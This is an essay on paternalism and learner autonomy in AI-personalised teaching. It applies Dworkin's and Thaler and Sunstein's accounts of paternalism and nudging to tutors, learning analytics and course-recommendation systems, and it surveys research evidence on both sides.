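# Paternalism and Learner Autonomy in AI-Personalised Feedback and Nudges

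## How AI tailors teaching, and what paternalism and autonomy mean

In AI-personalised teaching, software decides for each student which comments to make, when to send a reminder and which exercise to set next. Schools, universities and online courses use it to give each student some of the attention that a private tutor would give. Students used to make some of these decisions themselves, such as when to start an essay or whether to ask for help. If software makes such a decision against the student's wishes and for the student's own good, this is paternalism. Philosophers have mostly discussed paternalism in connection with seat belts, drugs and doctors. How much it matters in education depends on what "learner autonomy" means, and researchers use the term in several senses.

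### What the software adapts

Feedback on a student's work is the most familiar thing for AI to tailor. Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Feedback*, a report from a workshop of 50 researchers, that feedback is meant to tell learners where they stand in relation to a goal and how to close the gap. They note that explanations, hints and worked examples usually help more than a bare "right" or "wrong", although a plain score can also help, as in automated essay marking.

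Software also determines when to contact a student, and whether to contact anyone else. *Learning analytics and its paternalistic influences* (Jones, 2017) describes a student at the University of Washington Tacoma who had told a system named Persistence Plus that she was anxious about mathematics. Before her next quiz, the system pointed her to material on managing that stress. An alert uses the same kind of information but goes to a teacher or adviser.

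In adaptive sequencing, software picks the next exercise based on an estimate of what the student already knows. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* that such systems now also determine which hints a learner gets, when she may advance, and which later courses stay open to her.

Personalised feedback and nudges rely on the same loop. The software collects data about what the student does and uses it to estimate her state, such as which skills she has mastered or how likely she is to drop out. It then chooses an action, which may be to do nothing, observes her response, and uses that response in the next estimate. Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of such data to understand or change how people learn.

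This kind of loop needs a target. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär (2024), in *Student Autonomy and Learning Analytics*, give the example of an air conditioner, which regulates itself towards a set temperature. Machine learning lets a system revise its own rules for reaching its goal, but the goal still comes from outside the system. In a university, the goal might be good grades, few drop-outs or quick degrees, and the student may not share it.

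Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, built a tutor for students solving calculus problems on paper. The student props a phone above the page. At regular intervals, the tutor, which runs on a language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT), receives the latest picture of the page and earlier ones, then either writes a message or stays silent. In one exchange, a student wrote "-1", the tutor commented without being asked, and the student asked a follow-up question.

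Tutors like this are recent. In *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents*, Li and Zheng (2026) report that older teaching agents mostly followed fixed rules and had a limited range of dialogue. Language models let tutors write a comment or message about a student's own paragraph or equation, and made it much easier to build tutors that speak first. Li and Zheng reviewed 52 studies from late 2022 to early 2025 and divide the new agents into reactive ones, which wait for a question, and proactive ones, which start the exchange. One of their examples, PeerGPT, joins children's group work, where it can structure the task, guide the conversation and sum up the children's ideas.

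A tutor that can start a conversation has to decide whether to speak, and current ones usually do. *DICE* (2026) notes that existing language-model tutors reply at every turn. In its simulated lessons, one tutor asked three more guiding questions after the student had already given the correct answer. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) reports that, in tests where a language model also played the student, AI teachers stepped in early and often, even when the student would have got the answer alone. Human teachers waited longer. Real learners do not necessarily mind unrequested help. Those who received it from the handwriting tutor rated it as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often.

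Kotalwar and colleagues randomly assigned 117 adults to that tutor, to one that could see the page but waited for questions, or to one that could not see the page. In a randomised trial like this, a later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the version people received, not from the kind of person who chose it. Researchers often express the difference in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores in the group. An effect of 0.2 SD would put an average student ahead of about 58 percent of a class whose scores follow a bell curve, instead of 50 percent.

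### What makes an act paternalistic

The definition that Jones applies to learning analytics comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. One party acts paternalistically towards another if and only if

- the act limits the other's autonomy;
- the act goes against what the other currently prefers, wants or is disposed to do; and
- the party intends to spare the other some harm or bring the other some benefit.

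An act is paternalistic only if all three conditions hold. If it limits nothing, it is advice or information, and if the student wants it, it is a service. A university that keeps a student out of a laboratory course because the room has only twenty benches limits her against her wishes, but it does so for safety or order, not for her own good.

Dworkin has worded the preference condition in more than one way. In Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, the act takes place "without the consent" of the person. The difference matters when a student doesn't know that software is steering her. She has neither consented nor refused, so the consent wording covers her case automatically, while the preference wording requires asking what she wants. The preference wording is more useful for personalised software because it distinguishes between classmates who want different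 things from the same system.

The encyclopedia version also requires that the person acts *only* for the other's good, though Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strong. It probably is in education, because a university that follows up with a struggling student usually hopes both to help her and to improve its own completion rate. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters.

Dworkin prefers a definition of paternalism that leaves open whether a paternalistic act is wrong. Few people would object to some of his examples, such as a philosophy department that requires its students to take logic.

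People who accept some paternalism disagree about how much, and Dworkin sorts their views in two ways. One is the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, which depends on whether the person knows what she is doing. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man who is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and cannot be made to understand the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him. In a course, a soft paternalist would let software block a student from dropping a module until she confirms she knows she needs it to graduate. A hard paternalist might keep the block even after that.

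Weak paternalism permits interference only when people choose means that will defeat their own goals, while strong paternalism also permits overriding the goals themselves. Suppose a student wants to pass statistics and revises by rereading her notes, which will not be enough. Weak paternalism would permit software that makes her solve problems. But if she wants only a bare pass, so that she has time for her orchestra, pushing her towards a top grade means treating her goal as mistaken, which only a strong paternalist can defend. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a related distinction based on the standard by which a person's judgement counts as mistaken. The standard may be part of her own outlook, including that of her "ideal" self, or it may be wholly external. The "ideal self" makes this distinction hard to apply, since a designer can always suppose that an ideal version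 of the student would love statistics.

### Nudges and choice architecture

Much personalised software arranges options without removing any. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this arrangement choice architecture, and *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) calls the person who creates it a choice architect. On a course website, choice architecture includes the order of the links, pre-ticked boxes, when a message appears and how many clicks it takes to dismiss it.

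A nudge is a change in how options are arranged that steers a choice without removing options or adding large burdens. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, counts reminders, warnings, default rules and satellite navigation as nudges, but excludes taxes, subsidies and fines. By the same test, a study tip is a nudge, but deducting a mark for ignoring it is not.

Defaults strongly influence what people choose. An opt-in rule means nothing happens until a person agrees, while an opt-out rule means it happens unless the person refuses. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) cite a study of American workplace pensions in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent under the opt-out rule, even though employees had the same options under both rules.

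Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalistic" more loosely than Dworkin does. For them a policy is paternalistic if its designer chose it to influence people's choices so as to make them better off. Such a policy need not limit anyone or go against anyone's wishes, so they can defend a "libertarian" paternalism that leaves people free to choose otherwise. Dworkin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "benevolence" could replace their "paternalism" without losing anything important. The two sides often agree about the facts of a case and differ only over the label, and the same is true of many disputes about whether educational nudges are paternalistic.

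### What researchers measure when they measure autonomy

A learner is autonomous in the full sense when she acts on goals and judgements she understands and endorses. This is hard to measure, and studies that report on "autonomy" or "agency" usually measure something narrower.

Borchers and colleagues focus on decision authority, which they define as the power to initiate, veto or override an action that affects learning, and they ask who holds it for each decision. Several parties usually share it. An institution sets the requirements, a platform turns them into screens and defaults, an algorithm ranks the options, a teacher may overrule the ranking, and the student acts within what is left. Borchers and colleagues argue that a student's activity is poor evidence of her authority, because she can click, answer and persist inside a sequence she had no part in choosing.

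Other studies examine how free the learner feels. Most draw on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, Ryan and Deci (2020) hold that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (a sense of initiative and ownership in what one does), competence (a sense that one can succeed and grow) and relatedness (a sense of belonging). A student who drills vocabulary because she sees the point acts autonomously, even if she finds it dull. If she does it to escape punishment or guilt, she acts under control.

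Autonomy doesn't require options either. Ryan and Deci observe that a person with no alternatives can still feel autonomous if she accepts the value of the one thing available, and that choosing between two things she doesn't want won't make her feel autonomous. They also distinguish structure, which includes clear expectations, consistent rules and informative feedback, from control, which is pressure to think or behave in a set way without regard to the student's own view. In their account, students do best with plenty of both structure and support for autonomy. On this theory, a fairly strict program could leave students feeling free, provided it gave them reasons and took their perspective into account.

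A third group of studies looks at whether the learner can manage without help. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär quote Henri Holec's 1979 definition, influential in language teaching, of an autonomous learner as one "capable of taking charge of his own learning". The related idea of self-regulated learning covers the skills involved: planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own study. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär object to treating those skills as the whole of autonomy. They compare a student who efficiently regulates herself towards goals that other people think she should have to an air conditioner. Asking her to set her own goals helps only partly, since she may adopt what everyone around her expects. On their view, a student can be autonomous while facing outside demands, as every student does, if her own convictions guide how she responds to them.

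A learner's authority, felt freedom and independent skill can increase or decrease separately. A student may hand over every decision to a course she believes in, feel entirely free while taking it, and finish unable to plan a week's revision. In a video-lesson study cited by Kotalwar and colleagues, learners felt more choice and control with a mentor that waited for questions than with one that spoke first, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that a system "reduced autonomy" until they know which of these the researchers measured.

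### Four cases

Suppose that a first-year student is taking statistics, and that the university sets up its software for her good. The verdicts under Dworkin's definition, with the preference wording, are these:

| What the software does | Does it limit her autonomy? | If she welcomes it | If she objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of a deadline | No | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
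| Alerts her tutor unless she opts out | Somewhat | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic, until she finds and uses the opt-out |
| Locks exercises until she has mastered earlier ones | Yes | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Withholds answers while she is working | Depends on her claim to the answer and her other sources | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic where it does limit her |

A deadline reminder may irritate a student, but she can dismiss it and carry on as before. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dworkin similarly holds that the warning on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein, who define paternalism more loosely, would still call the reminder paternalistic. But if the software tells students who often submit late that the deadline is Wednesday when it is Friday, it deceives them for their own good, and Dworkin lists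 lying among the clear cases of interference.

The alert to her tutor is harder to judge. It takes over her decision about whether to tell anyone that she is struggling. She loses nothing she wanted to keep if she is glad of the tutor's call, but she does if she wanted to sort things out privately, and the opt-out protects her only if she knows it exists. Dworkin's two wordings give different answers if she never noticed the setting but would be pleased about it, because the alert then reaches her tutor without her consent but not against her preferences. The motive also matters. Jones remarks that advocates of learning analytics often judge it by retention and graduation figures, and an alert that exists mainly to protect those figures is at least partly surveillance for the institution's benefit.

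The locked sequence clearly limits the student, and because it removes an option, it isn't a nudge. Whether it is paternalistic depends on the student's preference. Borchers and colleagues report that learners often prefer to give up some control over task selection because choosing is a burden. The lock suits a student who signed up to have someone else put the material in order, but it is paternalistic towards one who already knows the early chapters and needs the last one by Friday. Preferences also change, so a student who was grateful for the lock in September may resent it in November. Since Dworkin's condition refers to current preferences, the lock is then paternalistic towards her. Someone who prefers the consent wording could answer that she agreed to the lock in September and that her agreement still stands.

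The chatbot that withholds answers is the most disputable of the four cases. Kotalwar and colleagues built a tutor that is instructed to withhold the final answer during an attempt, though it may show a struggling student a worked intermediate step and can explain the whole solution afterwards. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear interference with autonomy, but it is not obvious that a student has a right to the answer to an exercise. The tutor's restriction is a real limit if her school has blocked every other source, but hardly one if she can get the answer from another chatbot in ten seconds.

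At midnight the student wants the answer, but over the term she wants to understand statistics. A tutor that withholds the answer overrides her current preference to serve her own larger goal, which is weak paternalism. If she only wants to finish the homework and never cared about understanding statistics, only strong paternalism can justify the refusal. The students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), however, consistently preferred a tutor that supported their thinking to one that replaced it. Refusing to give the answer takes a decision away from the student, but it can still leave her feeling freer. In research that Ryan and Deci review, teachers who supported autonomy tended to resist giving answers, and telling students the answers was associated with lower autonomous motivation.

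The same lock or refusal may thus be paternalistic towards one student but not towards a classmate. A designer cannot tell the two cases apart from the software or from usage records, since students' intent and refusal may go unobserved, as Borchers and colleagues note. A student who works through every locked exercise on schedule may agree with the order, or may have given up objecting.

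## The case for steering learners

Defenders of steering think a designer should often steer students even when she cannot tell which of them welcome it. Their best-known theory is Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism, which allows steering as long as people stay free to choose otherwise. Thaler and Sunstein wrote mainly about pensions, food and consumer law, but their reasoning applies with little change to a course website. Other arguments for steering are specific to education, and some of these would justify more than a nudge.

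### Somebody has to arrange the options

The argument from inevitability runs as follows:

- Every course presents its material in some order and with some defaults, and these affect what students do.
- The designer therefore influences students whatever she does.
- Influence that aims at students' good is better than random or harmful influence.
- Therefore she should pick the arrangement that is best for students.

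Thaler and Sunstein describe a cafeteria director who finds that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make them better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) add the option an anti-paternalist would want, which is to give customers whatever they would choose on their own, but argue that such a choice often doesn't exist. If people take apples when apples come first and cake when cake comes first, the director has no earlier preference to follow. Making everyone choose explicitly would also be a little paternalistic, because many people would rather not choose.

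Like the layout of a cafeteria line, the design of an AI tutor influences what people choose. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more AI help when they had to give up less for each request. Anyone who builds a tutor has to decide how many clicks or points, or how much waiting, a request for help requires. Leaving students alone with an ordinary chatbot is also a design choice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes current assistants as optimised only for short-term helpfulness, and reports that people's performance dropped sharply once the assistant was gone.

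Critics reply that even if some influence is unavoidable, not every influence is justified. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, distinguish a setting that happens to affect behaviour from a person who sets out to change it, because only the person is responsible. Without that distinction, they say, one could argue that killing is justified because everyone dies eventually. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch similarly object that deliberately shaping choices "imposes the will of one agent on another".

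Pedersen (2022) quotes and answers that complaint in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*. He argues that a designer may consider what she is contributing to, since she will contribute to people's choices anyway, and that it is often up to her how she organises her own cafeteria or website. Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, makes the weaker claim that it is reasonable to object to particular nudges, but not to nudging in general.

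That seems right, but the argument only rules out the view that designers should have no influence at all. It does little to show which influences are acceptable. The order of links on a page plausibly falls within the designer's own sphere. It is less obvious that this holds when software uses a student's confession of anxiety to time a message.

Sunstein and Thaler's safeguard against bad designers is the right to opt out. Hansen and Jespersen doubt that this right protects people much, since designers use nudges exactly where people tend not to exercise such freedoms. Defenders of steering can reply that very few employees leave a pension plan after automatic enrolment, and Thaler and Sunstein suggest choosing the default that the fewest people reject. But Thaler and Sunstein also think defaults work partly through inertia, so a low opt-out rate could mean that people are content or that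 they never got round to leaving.

### Students misjudge what helps them

Thaler and Sunstein reject as "obviously false" the assumption that people always choose in their own best interest. Applied to studying, the argument is:

- Students want to learn the material.
- They often choose methods that teach them less, because those methods feel easier.
- Teachers or software can often identify the better methods.
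- Therefore steering students towards those methods gives them more of what they want.

This supports only weak paternalism, because students keep their own goal.

Mathematics practice provides some of the clearest evidence. Pupils usually learn more from interleaved practice, which mixes problem types in one assignment, than from blocked practice, which groups problems of one type together. In *Students' Perceptions of Effective Math Learning Strategies*, Hartwig and Rohrer (2025) had 174 American pupils aged 12 to 13 try a worksheet containing both, then asked them about two imaginary assignments, one mostly blocked and one interleaved. Sixty-five percent thought the mostly blocked one would prepare them better for a test a month later, against 22 percent for the interleaved one, and 72 percent liked the blocked one more. The survey can't show what pupils would do with real homework, but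 Hartwig and Rohrer also review experiments in which people learned to recognise painters' styles both ways, and many still thought blocking worked better when they had scored higher after mixing.

The usual explanation is that people mistake effort for a sign of failure. *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* sets out this "misinterpreted-effort hypothesis", in which learners assume they have learned material that is easy to process, although many effective methods are harder at first. A meta-analysis cited in *Dealing with Desirable Difficulties* found a correlation of −0.355 between students' perceived effort and how much they thought they had learned. Perceived effort would then account for only about an eighth of the variation in those judgements, so other factors must matter too.

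University students also misjudge how much they are learning, though not always. TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are* describes an experiment in which Harvard physics teachers randomly split a course into two groups. One group had an active-learning class while the other heard a lecture, and the groups swapped for the next topic. Students learned more in the active classes, but most felt they had learned more from the lectures, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann et al., 2024) reports a similar swap with 146 medical students, who scored 0.27 SD higher after the interactive session and also rated their learning 0.56 SD higher. They had done team-based learning the year before, which may have taught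 them its value.

Students also misuse help. Some avoid it. Students using the logic tutor in *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) requested a median of zero hints per problem, although some may not have needed any. Others "game the system", for example by clicking through hints until the answer appears. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) reports that earlier studies repeatedly linked this habit to worse learning, and cites a theory that it is "self-regulated non-learning", in which students manage their work skilfully but towards the wrong goal.

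Sunstein and Thaler's example of a bad chooser is a chess novice, whose moves "could easily be improved by some helpful hints". A later 12-week online training programme tested hints on 216 chess-club members, about half of them 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Everyone received automatic tips at critical positions, but one group could also ask the app to reveal the best move, Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that this group improved by 30 percent, while the group that received only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent.

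Comparing groups with different software gives stronger evidence for steering than comparing students who ask for a lot of help with those who ask for little. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) warns that heavy users may do badly because struggling students seek more help. This possibility weakens both the evidence on gaming and the logic-puzzle finding that people who requested AI help did worse after losing it. Students who are steered can also still misjudge how much they have learned. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a study in which pupils with an unrestricted chatbot felt they had learned as much as their peers but did worse on the exam. Pupils with a guided tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they only matched the pupils without AI.

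A student who picks a less effective study method may not be making a mistake. Carpenter and Sanchez (2025), in *A closer look at students' knowledge of effective learning strategies*, surveyed 185 undergraduates. Of the 67 who rated spacing their study over several days as highly effective, more than half gave the time or planning it takes as a reason for not doing it. A student with a job and five courses may be right to cram for one of them, and software that spreads her revision over three weeks would overrule her priorities.

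Supporters of steering argue that when people act against their own better judgement, the cause is often a lack of willpower. Thaler and Sunstein count this among the causes of bad choices, and note that some diners would be glad to have desserts kept out of sight. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* says that chess players with on-demand help were fully aware that they relied on it too much, yet used it more and more. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) similarly suggests that students may intend to learn at first but then use the AI quite differently.

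Thaler and Sunstein test whether steering makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) admits that the test is ambiguous, because it could mean people's judgement before the nudge or after it, and the nudge may have changed what they want. This ambiguity is a bigger problem in education, because teachers often hope to change what students want. The test works best when a student has stated a goal in advance, because the software can then hold her to it.

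Another objection is that schools should correct the misjudgement instead of working around it. White, whose book the Independent Institute reviewed, argues that nudges shield people from mistakes they could learn from. In *Optimizing self-organized study orders*, correcting students' beliefs and prompting them led more of them to choose interleaving. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested an add-on that coaches students to ask a chatbot more specific questions. Among 40 college students, those with the add-on retained more than those who only had training beforehand.

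Supporters of steering can reply that information alone does little, as several studies cited by Carpenter and Sanchez found, and that a prompt in the middle of a task is itself a nudge. This is fair, but anyone who makes this reply also concedes that a prompt may be enough where a designer would otherwise have used a lock.

### Education is already paternalistic

Schools steered students long before they had software, and defenders of personalised systems can appeal to that precedent:

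- Curricula, deadlines and compulsory attendance limit students for their own good, whether or not the students agree.
- Most people accept this because a novice cannot yet value what she has not learned.
- A novice is no better placed to judge the order of exercises or the timing of feedback.
- Therefore software may make these decisions for her too.

Sunstein remarks that "any educational system is replete with nudges". Compulsory attendance goes well beyond a nudge. *A nudge for positive behaviours* (Tate, 2023) describes how universities already use pop-ups, notifications and reminders to get students to attend classes and meet deadlines.

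Sunstein and Thaler's account of when choice benefits people explains why novices are a special case. People choose ice cream well because they know the flavours, but a tourist with an unfamiliar menu may be better off with the waiter's suggestion. A first-year student deciding whether to study probability before regression is much like the tourist, since she would need to know some statistics to judge. The argument for steering her weakens as she learns. Sunstein and Thaler also favour choice when people's preferences vary and when they value choosing for its own sake, and both are often true in education.

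Education also offers less precedent for paternalism than it seems to. Deadlines help teachers to mark on time, and compulsory schooling benefits people other than the pupil, so neither is purely for the student's own good. Sunstein and Thaler cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson's three criteria for justified paternalism: impaired judgement, a temporary and reversible intervention, and a serious and irreversible harm to prevent. Teaching a beginner may meet the first two, but a badly chosen exercise is hardly an irreversible harm. Sunstein and Thaler think these criteria overlook defaults, which influence people whether or not anyone justifies them.

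Even if teachers have this authority, it may not pass to a company's software. A teacher knows her pupils, answers to the school and can change her mind when a pupil argues with her. A vendor may care more about how long pupils use the product. Hansen (2013) points out that people can nudge "for profit" as well as for good, as when McDonald's staff ask whether a customer wants the large meal. Even when no vendor is involved, it matters what learners are steered towards. Slade and Prinsloo, in *Learning Analytics*, quote the education theorist Gert Biesta's point that what counts as "effective" depends on what is educationally desirable.

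Defenders of steering grant that planners make mistakes and face bad incentives, but argue that imperfect planners should be compared with imperfect choosers. Teachers are imperfect as well. Carpenter and Sanchez cite a study in which university instructors understood spacing but had strong misconceptions about interleaving. Defenders can add that schools have always used commercial textbooks without handing their authority to the publisher.

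The textbook comparison holds only if the school keeps control. A teacher can read a textbook before assigning it, but she can't check in advance everything a system will do with thirty different pupils, so she would need to be able to inspect and overrule its decisions. Competition, which Sunstein and Thaler expect to keep a private cafeteria in check, also works less well here, because the school buys the software and the pupils have to use it.

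### Foreseeing failure may create a duty to act

If a university can see failure coming, doing nothing starts to need a defence:

- The university's data show that a particular student will probably fail.
- It has an action available that would make failure less likely, at a reasonable cost.
- By enrolling her, it took on some responsibility for her education.
- Therefore it ought to act, even if she has not asked for help.

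Slade and Prinsloo cite several authors who hold that institutions have an obligation to act on what they learn from analytics. Their own sixth principle is that higher education must use data, and they call it "short-sighted in the extreme" to ignore information that could serve an institution's goals. Hansen and Jespersen sketch a similar argument about public officials, who may have a duty not to ignore what they know about how settings affect choices.

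All this depends on accurate prediction, and even a good model can raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students are going to fail. A model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. More than half of the 170 students it flags would have passed. Real models also work from incomplete records, since much studying happens outside the university's systems. Slade and Prinsloo warn that misdirected help can cause resentment and demotivation, and that a label based on a student's past can remain after the facts behind it have changed.

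The intervention also has to work. A tutor can give hints to the students who need them without improving their average results. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) tested a logic tutor that predicted when students needed help and gave hints unasked. Students needed help but got none on 12.5 percent of steps with this tutor and 26.6 percent without it. Part of this drop is automatic, because a step stops counting as missed help once the tutor gives a hint. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* reports an earlier comparison in which unrequested hints made no difference to performance in training and did no harm on the later test. It also cites a study in which such hints increased learning among low performers.

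The best reply from those who favour steering is that the action should match the certainty of the forecast. An unnecessary offer of tutoring wastes only a little time, so it requires less certainty than barring a student from a course, which could set the student back a year. Slade and Prinsloo accept that an institution may decline to act when the benefit is small or the money would do more good elsewhere. They would give students classed as high-risk extra chances to prove the forecast wrong, and would let students opt out of personalisation if they understand the consequences. But they also ask whether it is ethical to ignore evidence that predicts failure.

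With these limits the duty is quite plausible, but it is mostly a duty to tell the student about the forecast and offer help. It gives much less support to overriding a student who has heard the forecast and still declines help. Slade and Prinsloo ask what such a student owes the institution, but they leave the question open.

### The empirical claims behind the case

The argument from inevitability needs little evidence beyond the fact that arrangements affect choices. Anything stronger depends on further claims:

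- **Steering changes what students do.** Large effects of defaults on pension enrolment do not establish that a reminder will get a student to revise, which takes effort long after the click.
- **The system chooses better than the student would.** This has to hold for the particular student and task, and the gain has to survive when the software is gone.
- **Students' errors concern means.** If most students who avoid effective methods are protecting their time for something else, weak paternalism does not cover them.
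- **Predictions are accurate enough for the action they trigger, and the action improves results.** A model that is good enough to justify a message may be far too weak to justify a lock.
- **Students notice the steering and can easily refuse it.** Otherwise the opt-out protects nobody, and the "libertarian" half of libertarian paternalism is missing.
- **The system's target is the student's learning.** Schools can check this only if vendors disclose what their software optimises.

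## The case for leaving decisions to learners

Even if a system predicts grades well and chooses good exercises, there is still a case for letting the student decide, because she has to live with the degree, debt and career that follow. She also knows things that aren't in the data, such as whether she must earn her rent this term, or whether she would rather struggle with physics than do well in a subject that bores her. Choosing is also a skill, and a student who always takes the recommended course gets little practice at it.

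Defenders of learner authority usually see no problem with advice, but they object when another party's judgement replaces the student's, especially if that party has something to gain or the student cannot see what is happening. Jones makes a similar argument about universities, where most students are legally adults, appealing to *Lernfreiheit*, the student's counterpart to a professor's academic freedom. Jones also fears that predictions will discourage students from taking academic risks. For example, a student who sees only courses that suit her record may never find out what else she could have liked.

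### Three systems that steer students

Jones's first case is Degree Compass, which recommends courses. The mathematician Tristan Denley built it in 2011 at Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, as Johnson (2018) recounts in *Are You Still There?*. It combines a student's record with the grades of hundreds of thousands of past students to give courses star ratings, much as Netflix did with films. Denley explains in *Austin Peay State University* that the highest ratings go to courses that the student needs to graduate, that are central to her major, and in which she will probably do well. A companion system, MyFuture, suggests majors.

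Jones objects that such a system presents "the path of least resistance" and so makes a student's choice less fully her own. Jones classes it as weak paternalism because no university seems to bar students from a course on a score alone. But that shows only that the system is mild, whereas paternalism is weak in Dworkin's sense when it serves the person's own goals. Degree Compass helps a student who wants to graduate on time, but works against one who wants to find out whether she is good at chemistry. It may not limit either of them much, since both can still choose other courses.

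The predictions are useful, but too rough to determine which courses a student should take. EDUCAUSE, an American association for university technology, reports that 89 percent of the students the system expected to pass did pass. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all students pass. At the universities, predicted grades were off by about 0.6 of a grade point on average, more than half the distance between a B and a C.

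Three students at Austin Peay gave Johnson different accounts of Degree Compass. One already knew that she wanted to study nursing and hardly used it. Another used it only because a professor required it, and it did not sway her. A third, less sure of his path, said it had helped him with a range of classes that "will blow your mind". The sample is small, and the university no longer tracked how many people used the system and had no figures on how many followed its advice, so it is unclear whether Degree Compass narrowed anyone's choices.

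D2L, the company that bought Degree Compass in 2013, stopped showing students their predicted grades because a bad forecast might discourage them or help cause the failure it predicted. The worry is reasonable, but the change also hides part of the basis for the recommendation. Jones wants universities to tell students what data a nudge is based on and what the nudge is for, and a vendor that withholds discouraging numbers can't fully do that.

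The second case is Class120, an app that uses a phone's location to check whether a student is in the right classroom. If she isn't, it can alert an adviser, a professor or her parents. Jones calls this strong paternalism, because it assumes that attending class should come before the student's other goals. She may be able to pass without the lectures, and she may need the hours for paid work. *Class Attendance*, a press article on the app, describes a student tester who was ill in bed when the app notified him that he had missed a class. After the launch, his parents would have received that message too.

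Campus Technology's *Lynn University To Track Student Attendance by iPad Location* (2015) reports that Lynn University in Florida planned to try Class120 to track attendance. The university's administrators cited data showing that students who missed a quarter of their classes had a 68 percent chance of a grade average below 2.0, roughly a C. That is a serious reason to care about attendance, but students often miss classes because they are ill, overworked or already failing, so making them attend might improve their grades much less than the figure suggests.

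Jones's label does not fit every user of Class120 either. The Setonian reports that students have to sign a release form and enter their own timetable. Indiana Public Media describes a son who told his father about the app, after which they agreed that it would help him attend. Because he asked for the app, it does not go against his preferences. The charge of paternalism is much more plausible for a student who might sign only because her parents pay the fees.

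In Jones's third case, the library of the University of Wollongong in Australia recorded students' loans and which electronic resources they opened, when and for how long. Instructors learned whether their students were using the library and nudged those who were not. Library use rose at once. Jones notes that nobody showed the students read anything more useful, and fears that people who know they are watched will choose reading that looks good in the records. This could happen even if instructors never saw the titles, as long as students suspected that instructors could see them.

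### Who gains from the steering

Jones also argues that the benefits of steering may go mainly to the institution. Students who stay enrolled keep paying fees, and those who graduate quickly cost less to teach. Both outcomes improve the figures that accreditors and the public use to judge a university. Jones rejects the reply that students benefit indirectly from these gains, and asks universities to show that students benefit directly.

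Retention matters to the universities that buy learning analytics systems. In *Learning Analytics and the Empowerment Paradox*, Clark (2025) lists retention, engagement and wellbeing as three reasons British universities often give for adopting learning analytics. Clark also cites a 2024 survey in which 29 percent of UK universities used such systems in at least half of their courses.

Graduating usually benefits the student more than the university. By Denley's own analysis, the six-year graduation rate at Austin Peay rose from 33 to 37.4 percent in the early years of Degree Compass, and the increase was larger among low-income students, from 25 to 31 percent. If the system contributed to these gains, it is odd to say that it mainly served the university. It is hard to tell whether it did contribute, because the university was running about 20 student-success programmes at the time. Retention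 later fell from 71 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2017, slightly below its 2010 level.

Jones's charge is stronger when the university's interests differ from the student's. Some students would do better to transfer, take a year off or attempt a course they might fail, and a system designed to improve retention will tend to steer them away from all three. Jones shows that universities have an incentive to do this, but not that any particular student ended up worse off. A university could reduce the suspicion by giving students a say in the system's goals. *Learning Analytics within Higher Education* (2023) proposes student voice as a way to reconcile helping students with respecting their autonomy. Clark interviewed 19 people at seven UK universities and analysed 16 policy documents, and similarly concludes that whether people find analytics supportive or disciplinary depends on who has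 knowledge, control and a voice.

### Nudges that adjust to each person

Most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein discuss stay the same for everyone. Yeung (2016), a legal scholar, argues in *'Hypernudge'* that nudges driven by large amounts of data are far more powerful because they keep changing. Yeung compares Google Maps with a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic, and suggests a new route if the driver ignores a turn.

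Such a system changes what a person sees in response to what she does. It also sends data to the designer, who can store them and use them for something else, and it revises each person's options based on trends among all its users.

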